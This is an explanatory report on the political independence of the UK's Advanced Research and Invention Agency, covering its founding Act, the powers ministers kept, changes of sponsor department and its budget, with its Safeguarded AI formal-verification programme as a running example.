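# ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and the political independence of arm's-length research agencies

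## What ARIA is and how politics can reach a research agency

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds scientific research with a high chance of failure. Parliament created it by an Act of 2022, and it began work in January 2023. Most public funders of science ask panels of researchers to rank competing applications. ARIA instead hires a few programme directors for fixed periods and lets each of them choose a research goal, pick the teams to pursue it, and start or stop their projects. According to ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026), the agency had 86 staff and 15 programmes on 31 March 2026, and had committed over £500 million to programmes that support more than 200 teams. It spent £152.3 million in that financial year. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for most public research funding in Britain, was spending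 about £8 billion a year when ministers proposed ARIA in 2021.

### Arm's length, sponsors and grant in aid

The government funds an arm's-length body, but the body's own board and staff run it from day to day. The UK government's *Public bodies* guidance divides such bodies into three types. An executive agency, such as the one that issues driving licences, has its own management but is legally part of a ministry. A non-ministerial department, such as the tax authority, is a department without its own minister. A non-departmental public body, such as ARIA, is outside the ministries and usually has its own legal personality. ARIA is a corporation, and its property does not belong to the Crown.

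A unit inside a ministry has no such separate existence, so ministers can redirect, merge or shut it by administrative decision. In July 2026, for example, a new prime minister moved the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government team that tests advanced AI models, to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The move was one item in a long list in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. To redirect, merge or shut ARIA, ministers would have to use powers in the Act or ask Parliament to change it.

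Each arm's-length body has a sponsor department, the ministry that passes on its funding and answers for it in Parliament. The two negotiate a framework agreement, which sets out who decides what. Ministers still generally set public bodies' objectives, often in a yearly letter to the chair, according to *Public bodies*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. ARIA is exempt from this custom. In the *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), its sponsor at the time, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), accepted that ARIA and not ministers would decide which programmes to run. Few public bodies have this freedom, even though many have a board and a legal personality.

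Grant in aid is money a sponsor department pays an arm's-length body for its general work. The body can spend it on anything within its remit, whereas an ordinary grant is for a specific purpose. Parliament approves a limit for each year within the sponsor's budget. ARIA draws the cash in instalments on written application, and whatever it has not drawn by the end of the financial year lapses. But research contracts run for longer than a year. At the end of March 2026, ARIA had active research agreements worth £514.1 million in total, against a spending limit of £183.9 million for the year, so much of what it had promised its teams depended on later years' budgets.

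### Where ARIA came from

ARIA is modelled on an American agency, the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the United States founded in 1958 and later renamed DARPA by adding "Defense" to the name. DARPA hires technical experts as programme managers for a few years at a time and gives each of them a budget and wide discretion. It funded work on ARPANET, which grew into the internet, on a precursor of GPS and on the first weather satellite. The UK government's policy statement *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021) illustrates how a British version might work with a hypothetical engineer who applies with an idea for a flying personal transport device. Within weeks she has £50,000 to spend three months on a proper proposal, and if it succeeds, she gets £20 million over five years. Each of her decisions needs only two approvals, and she can drop one project and commission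 another as evidence comes in. DARPA's work broadly serves the Department of Defense, while ARIA has no single ministry as its customer. This gives ARIA a wider choice of subjects but leaves it without a powerful department that needs its results and might defend its budget.

Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, brought the idea into government. He told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, in *A new UK research funding agency* (2021), that Johnson had visited him on the Sunday before becoming prime minister in July 2019. Cummings set four conditions for taking the job, and Johnson accepted them: seriousness about Brexit, a doubled science budget, "some ARPA-like entity", and support for an overhaul of Whitehall, the central civil service. Cummings thought nearly all the world's science funders used the same measures of success and the same paperwork, and got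 much the same results. He wanted the new agency to have "extreme freedom" from Treasury business cases, procurement rules and civil service pay scales. It would have a director and at most four trustees, and ministers would have no part in spending decisions.

The UK government (2021) introduced its bill on 2 March, some months after Cummings had left Downing Street. He thought it contained too many restrictions. He feared that the agency would "half happen" and Britain would get one more funder working like the others, and was less worried that a government would lose interest in it. Wonkhe's *Dominic Cummings on ARIA and research funding*, a commentary on a higher-education policy site, was also sceptical of the history, arguing that ARPA in the 1960s was mostly busy with counter-insurgency in Vietnam and that the computer networking Cummings admired was a poorly regarded sideline. The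 objection weakens the claim that ARPA was built for discovery, but the sideline flourished while its superiors cared about something else, which gives some support to leaving programme managers alone.

The bill became law on 24 February 2022. Almost a year later, the Business Secretary, Grant Shapps (2023), wrote to a Commons committee about the agency's formal start, in a letter titled *Legal establishment of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)*.

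### Safeguarded AI and formal verification

One of ARIA's programmes, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million to develop mathematical guarantees for what AI systems produce. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, AI can now write software far faster than people can check that it is correct. The programme is building open-source tools that would let large numbers of AI agents produce code, control systems and scientific models, along with proofs that these are correct. If it works, people could use AI for tasks that now require a human supervisor, such as balancing an electricity grid. Since a revision in May 2026, the programme has concentrated on the tools and their use in cybersecurity.

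The underlying technique is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise specification, using an argument that a machine can check. Take a lift whose doors must never be open while it is moving. Even after ten thousand test rides without a fault, the next ride could have one. To prove the lift safe, an engineer writes down the controller's rules: the motor starts only when the doors are shut, and the doors open only when the motor has stopped. The lift begins at rest with its doors shut, which is a safe state, and neither rule allows a step from a safe state to an unsafe one, so no sequence of steps can end with the lift moving and its doors open. This guarantee covers only the lift as the engineer described it. If a worn sensor reports an open door as shut, the lift could move with its doors open even though the proof is still valid.

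### Five routes of political influence

Politicians can affect a research body in five ways, whether they object to its work or simply have other things on their minds.

1. They can close it. The coalition government that took office in 2010 had closed at least 106 public bodies by 2012, by the count in the Institute for Government's *Public bodies reform*.
2. They can cut its money. Under the same coalition, funding for executive non-departmental public bodies, NHS England aside, fell in real terms.
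3. They can direct its work. The government funds the Faraday Institution, for instance, solely to study the future of batteries.
4. They can choose its leaders. The Secretary of State, the minister in charge of the sponsor department, appoints ARIA's chair and appointed its first chief executive.
5. They can reorganise the government around it. In February 2023 Rishi Sunak broke up the ministry that sponsored ARIA, which was then a few weeks old.

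Outright closure is the most dramatic of these and is rare. The Institute for Government cites an audit of the bodies that dropped off the official list between 2016 and 2019, which found that the government had reclassified 143, merged or replaced 35, and closed seven outright. ARIA is also protected by law. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) state that ministers cannot dissolve it until ten years after the passing of the Act. A budget cut attracts less notice than a closure, and a budget that stays flat while prices rise may attract none. An appointment works more slowly, since a new chair may take years to change what an agency does.

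Unlike the other routes, reorganisation can affect an agency even if no politician has an opinion about it. A prime minister redraws the ministries for reasons of economic policy or party management, and the agencies attached to them come under new officials, who may know little about earlier understandings. ARIA's framework agreement, drawn up in February 2023, contains a stray reference to reporting arrangements with "the BEIS sponsors", although that ministry had just been abolished. After the next such reorganisation, Heloise Dunlop warned in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that these changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including new IT, the alignment of salaries and lost productivity. She was writing about ministries, and the direct cost should be smaller for an agency with its own staff and systems. For the agency, the larger risk is losing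 people who understood why the ministry had agreed to leave it alone.

Britain has used this route often. Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, was the seventh prime minister in ten years, according to The Stack's *UK tech industry pleads don't do it to rumours of DSIT's demise* (2026). He abolished DSIT immediately, and ARIA now names the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade as its sponsor. The table starts with the introduction of the bill, so its first two rows describe the ministry that was preparing the agency.

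| Prime minister | In office | Department responsible for ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Boris Johnson | July 2019 to September 2022 | Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) |
| Liz Truss | September to October 2022 | BEIS |
| Rishi Sunak | October 2022 to July 2024 | BEIS; from February 2023 Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) |
| Keir Starmer | July 2024 to July 2026 | DSIT |
| Andy Burnham | from 20 July 2026 | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) |

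### The claim for independence

The argument for keeping a research funder at arm's length from ministers is largely that it can sustain research that a minister would not choose, or might choose and then drop. A five-year programme that started on the day of ARIA's bill would have run under four prime ministers, each of whom could have preferred different research. In 2021 the UK government promised that ARIA "will not have its research focus set by Ministers". The governments of the United Kingdom's four nations repeated the principle in what the UK government's *ARIA independence agreement* calls a statement of political intent, which they did not mean the courts to enforce.

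Even if the claim is true, it covers only one kind of pressure, because industry can also put pressure on a funder. In March 2026 ARIA's board included the chief AI officer of Isomorphic Labs, a company in the same group as Google, and its outside advisers included the head of Google DeepMind. An agency wants such people because they know the field, but keeping ministers out of funding decisions doesn't address the interests they bring with them. ARIA deals with those interests separately, by requiring board members to declare them.

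Independence also does not guarantee good research. Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative member of the Science and Technology Committee, asked Cummings how a handful of people with so much discretion would avoid falling for the "tinfoil hat brigade". He replied that one has to pick the people very carefully, and that nobody had ever found an alternative to funders with good taste. That may be right, but outsiders cannot tell good taste from bad until the money has been spent. Meg Hillier, the Labour MP who then chaired the Public Accounts Committee, told Jonny Ball, in *Is Aria, the UK’s new R&D agency, the answer to low growth?*, that the agency "presents a challenge from a value-for-money perspective". The independence that protects good projects from political interference also prevents ministers from cancelling bad ones.

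The best evidence that ARIA is independent of politicians would be a programme that kept its money, its goal and its freedom to change plans after new ministers made clear they wanted something else. A change of course does not count against independence if the programme director made it for technical reasons and explained them publicly, since ministers gave ARIA the power to abandon plans as well as keep them. It would count against independence if ARIA's budget fell or its leaders left after a quarrel with ministers, or if its programmes drifted, without a good technical reason, towards whatever the government was promoting. Such drift is hard to prove because people can act on a guess about what a minister would like without ever receiving an instruction.

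A programme's survival is weak evidence that the law protects it. It may have lasted only because no minister ever thought about it, and the two cases look identical until somebody in power tries to interfere. Comparing ARIA with AISI helps a little. AISI also works on AI safety and has been through some of the same changes of government, but it has none of ARIA's legal protection. If AISI's funding and freedom to choose its work have held up as well as ARIA's, political goodwill may explain more of ARIA's survival than the Act does.

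## The ARIA Act 2022 and the powers ministers kept

The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022) is short, with fourteen sections and three schedules. It gives ARIA strong protection against a minister who wants to pick its research projects or close it before 2032. It gives very little protection against a minister who wants to cut its budget or replace its chair, and none against a prime minister who reorganises the ministries.

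### Directing the research

Section 2 allows ARIA to carry out research, turn the results into products and spread the knowledge, or to support others in doing so with grants, loans, prizes or investments in companies. The work can take place abroad and be in any science, including the social sciences, or in technology. The only requirement is that ARIA "have regard to the desirability" of benefiting the United Kingdom through economic growth, innovation or a better quality of life. Any one of these is enough, and almost any research could plausibly serve one of them, so a minister who disliked a programme on AI safety would find little in section 2 to use against it.

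Under section 3, ARIA "may" give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but carries a high risk of failure. It doesn't have to, so a cautious board could fund safe projects for years without breaking the law. The chair, Matt Clifford, overstated the section when he wrote in ARIA's latest annual report that the agency's appetite for risk remains high "as the ARIA Act mandates". The section is more useful for defending projects that fail. When a newspaper calls one a waste of public money, the board can reply that Parliament expected failures.

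ARIA's most important protection is that the ARIA Act gives ministers no power to direct how it allocates and spends its money. Ministers have that power over UKRI under the 2017 law that created it. Amanda Solloway, the junior minister who took the ARIA bill through its Commons committee, drew attention to the omission. She told MPs that the clause on grants was "as significant in what it does not say as in what it does", according to Hansard's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (Fifth sitting)* (2021).

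National security is the exception. Under section 5 the minister may direct how ARIA exercises its functions if the minister considers it "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security", and ARIA must comply. The Act does not define national security. Solloway assured the committee that the "necessary and expedient" threshold would limit overreach, but the Act uses "or", so a direction need only be expedient. Her examples were an order not to work with partners from a hostile country and an order to end a particular contract. Times Higher Education's *Ministers give ‘high-risk’ science funder 10 years to prove worth* (2021) reported that ministers would also be able to close whole programmes on these grounds. All these examples involve stopping something, but the wording looks broad enough to cover an order to start something.

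This matters more for Safeguarded AI than for most of what ARIA funds. A minister would struggle to find a security reason for interfering with research on the resilience of ecosystems, another of ARIA's interests, but tools that help people secure software against attack are much closer to the work of the intelligence agencies. Chi Onwurah, who led for Labour on the committee, argued in 2021 that whether Britain had a leading role in AI was itself a question of national security. Her amendment, printed in Hansard's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (Fifth sitting)* (2021), would have required ministers to report each year's directions to the Intelligence and Security Committee, the group of parliamentarians that oversees the intelligence agencies. Solloway rejected it because that committee's remit did not extend to the business department and, she said, nobody reported to it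 in this way about UKRI. Onwurah asked for a vote, but the Act contains no such reporting duty. No direction under section 5 is publicly known, but ministers do not have to announce one, so this is only weak evidence that they have never used the power.

Section 6 requires ARIA to give the minister any information he or she requests, but only in connection with the minister's own functions towards ARIA, such as setting its funding or appointing its members. Solloway contrasted this with the 2017 law, which lets ministers demand UKRI's strategy and delivery plan. She added that the department could still ask for more as a condition of funding, and it did. Under the framework agreement with DSIT, the chief executive presents a three-year strategy and a yearly corporate plan to the department, and ARIA sends it financial information every month. The agreement also gives the department access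 to "all records and personnel" and cites section 6 as the basis, although that section is narrower. Because the department sees ARIA's plans early, it can object to them early without formally issuing a direction.

### Money

Section 4 begins, "The Secretary of State may make grants to ARIA." It sets no amount or minimum, and it does not require the minister to pay anything. Daniel Zeichner, a Labour member of the bill committee, said that his party and the Scottish National Party had tried to fix this with some creative amendments, but knew that nobody could guarantee future money (Hansard, 2021).

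The minister can also attach conditions to a grant, and the Act does not restrict what they are. The government's explanatory notes to the *Advanced Research And Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022) say that conditions are usually set in letters from the department and require ARIA to follow the Treasury's general rules on public money. The notes add that conditions can affect the financial support ARIA gives its research teams, and its powers to borrow money and form companies.

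In principle, then, a minister could use a funding condition to achieve what the minister cannot order by direction, for instance by offering £200 million a year as long as half of it goes to defence. Solloway told the committee that the government had no such intention and that conditions would set a framework within which ARIA could choose freely. The UK government and the three devolved governments also promised, in their independence agreement, not to direct ARIA's funding "through legislation or other means". That seems to rule out the £200 million offer, but the courts would not enforce the promise. The wording of section 4 does not settle whether such a condition would be lawful, and a judge might still decide that it defeated the purpose of the Act.

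### Leaders and their pay

Schedule 1 divides ARIA's board into executive members, who run the agency, and non-executive members, who oversee it and must be in the majority. The minister appoints the chair and all the other non-executives except the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who gets a seat automatically. Ministers had appointed seven of the twelve people on the board in March 2026.

The minister also appointed the first chief executive. The business department named Peter Highnam of DARPA on 1 February 2022, three weeks before the Act became law, but he withdrew for personal reasons, according to a note on the UK government's *Dr Peter Highnam appointed as first CEO of ARIA* (2022). In July, Kwarteng (2022) told the Commons in *2022 Statement on the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* that he had appointed Ilan Gur as chief executive and Clifford as chair. The chair chooses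 every later chief executive and must consult the other non-executives first. The minister can refuse consent only on grounds of national security. Kathleen Fisher, who took over in February 2026 on a five-year term, is the first chief executive appointed under this rule. One page of ARIA's annual report describes the minister as appointing the chief executive, while another describes the chair as proposing the name. The Act supports the second description. A chief executive's term cannot exceed five years, and nobody can serve more than two terms.

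Ministers have more freedom to dismiss ARIA's non-executive members than its executives. A minister can remove the chief executive or another executive member only for reasons of national security, but can remove the chair or another non-executive for long absence, for unfitness, or on "such other grounds as the Secretary of State considers appropriate", which makes the first two grounds almost redundant. A minister who wanted to end a programme could therefore not sack the chief executive for keeping it, but could sack the chair, appoint someone more sympathetic, and leave the new chair to deal with the programme. This would take months and everybody would notice, which is some protection.

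Ministers also have a less obvious influence through pay. The chair sets the pay of executive members and ARIA sets the pay of its other staff, but both need the minister's consent, and the Act does not limit refusals to national security grounds. So a minister who cannot veto a candidate for chief executive could still decline to approve the salary. ARIA is unusually exposed to such refusals because it pays far more than most public bodies. Fisher's salary is between £380,000 and £385,000 a year. According to the framework agreement, the Chancellor agreed in September 2022 that ARIA could exceed the Treasury's approval thresholds in 24 senior posts, twenty of them for programme managers, scientists or heads of unit. Without this concession, which lasts ten years, ARIA would need approval each time it wanted to pay above the threshold for the people its model depends on.

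### Closing ARIA before and after 2032

Under section 8 a minister can dissolve ARIA by regulations, a form of law that needs no new Act. He or she would have to go through these steps:

1. Wait until ten years after the passing of the Act, which means late February 2032.
2. Consult ARIA and anyone else the minister considers appropriate. Solloway suggested that this could include the people ARIA funds and other experts.
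3. Put a draft of the regulations before Parliament and win a vote in both Houses.
4. Make the regulations. These can transfer ARIA's property, contracts and staff to the minister or another body, compensate people who lose by the closure, and amend other laws as a consequence.

The ten-year bar applies to making the regulations, so a minister could probably start consulting and drafting before the ten years are up. The government first proposed a broader power to amend other laws. After a House of Lords committee made recommendations on the bill, Freeman, the minister then responsible for it, told MPs that the government had replaced that power with a narrower one that could be used only if a minister dissolved ARIA.

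The department said in 2021 that it wanted to give ARIA long-term security because ambitious research requires patience. Ministers cannot use their power to dissolve ARIA until February 2032. The next general election has to take place by August 2029, and if the Parliament elected then lasts until 2034, the power will become available roughly in the middle of it. A government that comes to office in 2029 would have to wait more than two years to use the power, or pass an Act to abolish ARIA sooner. But any five-year programme that ARIA starts after February 2027 will end after ministers have gained the power to dissolve the agency.

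ARIA is also due for a formal review in 2032 under the framework agreement, and the Chancellor's concession on senior pay runs out that September. If the review goes badly, the minister will have the power to act on it straight away.

Despite section 8, Parliament could abolish ARIA before 2032 by passing a new Act, because no Parliament can bind a later one. The government proposed doing this in 2025 to NHS England, which Parliament had also set up by law. A bill takes months and uses parliamentary time that ministers would rather use for other things, and they would have to explain publicly why they want to abolish the agency. These obstacles may be enough to protect a small agency with few enemies. A government with a Commons majority might still find an Act easier than regulations in one respect, because the House of Lords can only delay most bills but can reject regulations outright,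 though it almost never does.

Cutting ARIA's funding would be simpler than either. An agency with a board and an office but no money for new projects would still satisfy section 8.

A prime minister can move ARIA from one ministry to another even more easily, without amending the Act. The Act gives its powers to "the Secretary of State" and does not name a department, and in British law any Secretary of State can exercise powers written this way.

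### What the framework agreement adds

The Act leaves most of the daily relationship between ARIA and its sponsor to the framework agreement of February 2023. The agreement creates no legal powers, but both sides undertake to follow it.

Much of it concerns the accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for a body's use of public money. At ARIA this is the chief executive. The sponsor department's top official is its principal accounting officer and designates ARIA's. Sarah Munby, who held that position at DSIT (2025), wrote that in most cases she remained ultimately responsible to Parliament even for money that arm's-length bodies administer. Officials therefore have a personal reason to watch what ARIA does, whatever ministers have promised. If ARIA's board tells the chief executive to do something that would breach an accounting officer's duties, the chief executive is supposed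 to refuse and inform the minister, who can then direct the chief executive to go ahead. The Act does not mention this power of direction, which a minister can use only for something the board already wants.

For a time, ARIA had most of the freedom Cummings had wanted from Treasury business cases, the formal justifications public bodies have to submit before large projects. The Treasury approved a single business case for the whole agency, and ARIA did not need to submit others to the Treasury or DSIT. But the exemption covered only the funding settlement announced in 2020, which has ended, and the published agreement contains no new exemption.

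A separate delegation letter sets out how much ARIA can spend without permission. DSIT reviewed these limits yearly and could issue new ones with the Treasury's agreement, so they are much easier to change than the Act. To spend more, ARIA must ask DSIT and sometimes the Treasury. It must also ask before any spending that is "novel, contentious or repercussive" ("repercussive" means likely to set a costly precedent for other public bodies). The agreement states that investing in novel or contentious research should not count as such spending; otherwise, ARIA would need approval for nearly everything it does.

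Other clauses let officials bring ministers' concerns about ARIA's activities to the board and require assurances that it has taken appropriate action. The department's director general for science, Alex Jones, assesses the chair's performance every year and attended three of the board's four meetings in 2025–26 as an observer. Such arrangements are common in public bodies and do not let officials choose research projects. But because the minister can dismiss the chair at will, and the official who assesses the chair attends board meetings, the chair has reasons to take even informal suggestions seriously.

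In other places the agreement protects ARIA better than the Act does. ARIA controls the timing and content of its own announcements. Until the 2032 review, the department can review ARIA only with ARIA's consent and must justify doing so in light of the agency's independence.

All these promises are vulnerable because the two sides can rewrite them without a vote in Parliament. In April 2023, two months after publication, they added a sentence saying that ARIA will have regard to whether its projects contribute to Britain's climate targets, according to DSIT's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023). Ministers had refused to put a climate duty into the Act. The new sentence is mild and leaves ARIA's freedoms intact, but the two sides could have added a stronger one in the same way.

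The agreement was due for review and updating by January 2026. The government's website still showed the 2023 version in June 2026, and ARIA's annual report cited the same version in July. Burnham abolished DSIT later that month. ARIA's freedom from routine Treasury and departmental approvals appears to depend on an agreement that is overdue for review and was made with a department that no longer exists. The new sponsor may keep the terms, but it could reopen them.

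### The argument over independence in 2021

During 2021, ministers asked Parliament to limit their successors' power over ARIA. Hansard's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* (2021) records Kwasi Kwarteng, then Business Secretary, telling the Commons in March that the bill limited ministers' ability to direct funding decisions, "as it should do". In *My intervention in the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill debate*, Redwood records asking Freeman how much influence he expected to have over the agency's plans and budgets. Freeman answered that the agency's structure was meant to avoid "meddling Ministers, even those with a good idea".

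Richard Fuller, a Conservative MP, gave a reason for this. He recalled a chart that Cummings had shown to a Commons committee, with a large circle for all the research worth exploring and a small segment for the part that governments fund. Fuller argued that governments crowd into the same segment because politicians everywhere set the priorities, and that ARIA could explore the rest if they kept their "sticky fingers" off it. Ottoline Leyser, who ran UKRI, made a more modest case in Hansard's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (First sitting)* (2021). She told MPs that UKRI already ran programmes to meet ministers' priorities, so ARIA was not the place to put responsibility for those. Her argument is stronger than Fuller's because even if ministers choose well, a second funder that took its priorities from them would add little.

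Ed Miliband, speaking for Labour, supported the bill but thought ministers were giving up too much control. He wanted the government to set ARIA a clear mandate and then keep out of its daily decisions. He pointed out that DARPA had never been detached from government, since the Department of Defense was its client and national security was its mission. Japan's Moonshot programme, another funder of ambitious research, worked towards seven goals chosen by the Japanese government. He also argued that elected representatives should decide what £800 million of public money is for, even if experts decide which projects to fund. He proposed climate change as ARIA's mandate for at least its first five years.

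Zeichner pressed the same point in committee with an amendment to rename the agency the Advanced Research and Engineering Projects Agency (AREPA), arguing that DARPA runs defined projects and does not simply invent things. He quoted a warning from James Wilsdon, a professor of research policy, that without more clarity MPs would be back in a few years "asking ourselves why it did not work". The minister said she preferred ARIA, with its musical reference, to an acronym that sounded like a flatbread.

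Miliband was right that setting a goal is different from micromanaging, but a goal still limits what an agency can fund. If the Act had followed his proposal and committed ARIA to climate research until 2027 or 2028, the agency could hardly have put £59 million into mathematical guarantees for AI. A later government might have chosen AI safety as the mission instead, but then the programme would have depended on that government staying interested.

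MPs sided with the government on 7 June 2021 and voted against changes to the agency's mission and transparency, as Research Professional News' *Aria bill progresses to third reading despite MPs’ concerns* (2021) reported. The article also reported that Solloway defended the "open mission" but conceded to the Commons science committee that each programme needed a clear focus. In the Lords, Baroness Chapman and Lord Fox proposed an amendment, printed in the UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill*, to add a "core mission" with a ministerial statement on it every two years. Lord Clement-Jones argued in December that an agency as bold as ministers promised would be ideal for tackling the climate emergency. Against this line of argument, another peer said that ARIA should "make its own choices, and not be bound by precedent", according to Hansard (2021). Parliament passed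 the Act without a mission, and Labour, in government since July 2024, has not added one. This may show respect for ARIA's independence, or only that ministers had more urgent bills to pass.

Fewer people complained that ministers had kept too much power. Onwurah objected to unreported security directions. Kirsty Blackman of the Scottish National Party wanted to give ministers more power by letting them dissolve ARIA within the ten years if it funded weapons, but she withdrew her amendment after Solloway replied. Mills & Reeve's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* (2022), a law firm's commentary, warned that the minister's remaining powers could compromise ARIA's independence on national security. That is a fair reading of section 5, but the powers over money and the chair are broader because a minister can use them without giving a security reason.

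### The powers, one by one

In the table, "free" means the minister does not have to show any particular ground, and "limited" means the Act restricts the grounds, purpose or procedure.

| Ministerial power | Where it comes from | Route of influence | Barred, limited or free | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose or cancel research programmes | No such power in the Act | Directing its work | Barred, except through security directions | None known |
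| Give national security directions | Section 5 | Directing its work | Limited to national security | None known; no duty to publish |
| Require information | Section 6 | Directing its work | Limited to the minister's functions, but wider in the framework agreement | Regular reporting under the agreement |
| Decide how much to pay ARIA | Section 4 | Cutting its money | Free | Yes, every year |
| Attach conditions to grants | Section 4 | Cutting its money or directing its work | Free, apart from political promises | Yes, through letters to ARIA |
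| Appoint the chair and most non-executives | Schedule 1 | Choosing its leaders | Free | Yes, including Clifford in 2022 and again in 2025 |
| Remove the chair or another non-executive | Schedule 1 | Choosing its leaders | Free, except for the Chief Scientific Adviser | None known |
| Appoint the first chief executive | Schedule 1 | Choosing its leaders | Free, but only once | Yes, in 2022 |
| Block later executive appointments | Schedule 1 | Choosing its leaders | Limited to national security | None known |
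| Remove an executive member | Schedule 1 | Choosing its leaders | Limited to national security | None known |
| Approve or refuse staff pay | Schedule 1 | Choosing its leaders | Free | Approvals yes; no refusal known |
| Make rules on conflicts of interest | Schedule 1 | Directing its work | Limited: either House can annul them | None known |
| Direct the form of the accounts | Schedule 1 | Directing its work | Limited to accounting matters | Yes |
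| Dissolve ARIA by regulations | Section 8 | Closing it | Barred until February 2032, then limited by consultation and votes in both Houses | No |
| Move ARIA to another department | Prime minister's general powers | Reorganising the government | Free | Yes, in 2023 and 2026 |

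## ARIA's budget from the £800 million pledge to the 2025 Spending Review

In the Budget of March 2020, Boris Johnson's government promised at least £800 million for the agency that became ARIA. When ministers introduced the bill a year later, they expected to spend the money by March 2025, the end of the 2024–25 financial year. By then ARIA had spent just under £40 million, or about 5% of the pledge. In the Spending Review of June 2025, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, promised it at least £1 billion more.

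### The slow start

ARIA opened nearly three years after the pledge and then gave its programme directors time to choose a field and draft a plan before they funded anyone. The first call for programme proposals went out in March 2024. Small "seed" projects began that May, and the first full programme projects began in July. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025) records spending of £7.9 million in the agency's first full financial year and £30.7 million in its second, of which only £16.5 million went on research. In the report, ARIA acknowledged that its late start had put its funding plan out of line with the original business case.

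The £800 million was a spending plan and had never been paid into an account, so ARIA did not have some £760 million left over in March 2025. ARIA was bound by a target for each year. The target for 2024–25 was only £27.6 million, and ARIA exceeded it by £3.1 million.

Meanwhile, ARIA was signing agreements much faster than it was spending. Their total value rose from £100 million in October 2024 to £295 million in March 2025. ARIA pays its teams after they have done the work, so most of the spending came later. In 2025–26 research spending rose almost eightfold, to £128.5 million. Of this, £14.6 million went to Mathematics for Safe AI, the field that contains Safeguarded AI.

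| Financial year | Limit or planned limit (£ million) | Spending (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | – | 7.9 |
| 2024–25 | 27.6 | 30.7 |
| 2025–26 | 183.9 | 152.3 |
| 2026–27 | 220 | |
| 2027–28 | 300 | |
| 2028–29 | 300 | |
| 2029–30 | 400 | |

### The 2025 settlement

The planned limits in the table come from the June 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set each ministry's budget for several years ahead. The review promised ARIA at least £1 billion over the four years to 2030, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025). On 30 October, DSIT (2025) published its research budgets, which gave ARIA an exact figure of £1,220 million for 2026–27 to 2029–30.

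If prices rise by 2% a year, the £400 million planned for 2029–30 will be worth about £370 million in 2025–26 money, twice ARIA's limit for that year. UKRI's budget is due to grow by only 13% over the same period, before adjusting for inflation.

DSIT's plan did not tie ARIA's money to any research topic, but it did qualify the amounts. The department described the figures as a guide and said it might move money between years, reallocate a programme's unspent money, or give lower priority to investment "that is not delivering the outcomes expected". That last caveat is awkward for an agency designed to tolerate frequent failure. Clifford had told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in November 2024 that he would be comfortable if all but one of ARIA's early programmes missed their objectives. In a footnote, DSIT also promised to look for chances to increase ARIA's allocation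 each year if new investment opportunities arose.

The largest instalment, a third of the £1,220 million, is due in 2029–30. The next general election could come a few months into that financial year, so a new government could reduce the instalment before ARIA had spent most of it.

### What Parliament approves

The Spending Review sets out what the government intends to spend, but Parliament approves money only one year at a time. Each year the department sends MPs a Main Estimate, a request for money for the financial year that has just begun. DSIT (2026) published its request for 2026–27 on 27 May 2026 and included £220.0 million for ARIA, the amount planned the previous October.

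MPs vote on that figure only as part of totals for the whole department, which include a capital budget of £15.2 billion. ARIA's share is listed in the accompanying explanation. DSIT warned that the shares could change during the year as ministers reallocated money that parts of the department had not spent. Towards the end of the year, the department submits a second request, the Supplementary Estimate, to revise the totals.

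Nearly all of ARIA's budget counts as capital, including the money for salaries. This helps ARIA slightly, because the 2025 Spending Review set capital budgets up to 2029–30 but day-to-day budgets only up to 2028–29.

Once Parliament has approved the money, ARIA can draw it without much argument. Kit Malthouse, a Conservative MP, pressed Clifford and Gur on this in September 2025, at the hearing published as the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025). He knew from experience that officials often start asking detailed questions when a public body requests its money. Clifford said that ARIA explained what the money was for but needed no further approval. Gur called the process "a finance-to-finance conversation" and said that the Treasury had examined ARIA's budgets intensively during the Spending Review. ARIA's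 money is therefore much more at risk when the Treasury draws up a new settlement every few years than it is from month to month.

When Fisher signed the 2025–26 accounts on 8 July 2026, DSIT had allocated ARIA's grant in aid only for 2026–27. The auditor identified no material uncertainty about ARIA's ability to keep operating for at least another year. At the end of March, ARIA had £13.1 million in the bank and owed £35.5 million, mostly to research teams for work they had already done. That is normal for a body that draws cash only as it needs it, but ARIA has no reserves to cover a shortfall in its grant.

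### A hypothetical 30% cut

The £514.1 million total for ARIA's research agreements includes work the teams had done by the end of March 2026. According to ARIA, the part still to come was £370.4 million: £202.9 million within a year and £167.5 million over the following four years. If ministers had cut ARIA's limit for 2026–27 by 30%, it would have fallen from £220.0 million to £154.0 million, which is less than the £202.9 million for that year.

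The table compares a cut in 2026–27 with a cut of the same proportion a year later. Both calculations keep running costs at their 2025–26 level of £23.7 million. The 2027–28 calculation also treats all £167.5 million as falling due in that year, which exaggerates the burden.

| £ million | 2026–27 | 2027–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned limit | 220.0 | 300.0 |
| Limit after a 30% cut | 154.0 | 210.0 |
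| Left for research after running costs | 130.3 | 186.3 |
| Due under agreements signed by March 2026 | 202.9 | 167.5 at most |
| Left for new agreements after the cut | −72.6 | 18.8 at least |
| Left for new agreements without the cut | −6.6 | 108.8 at least |

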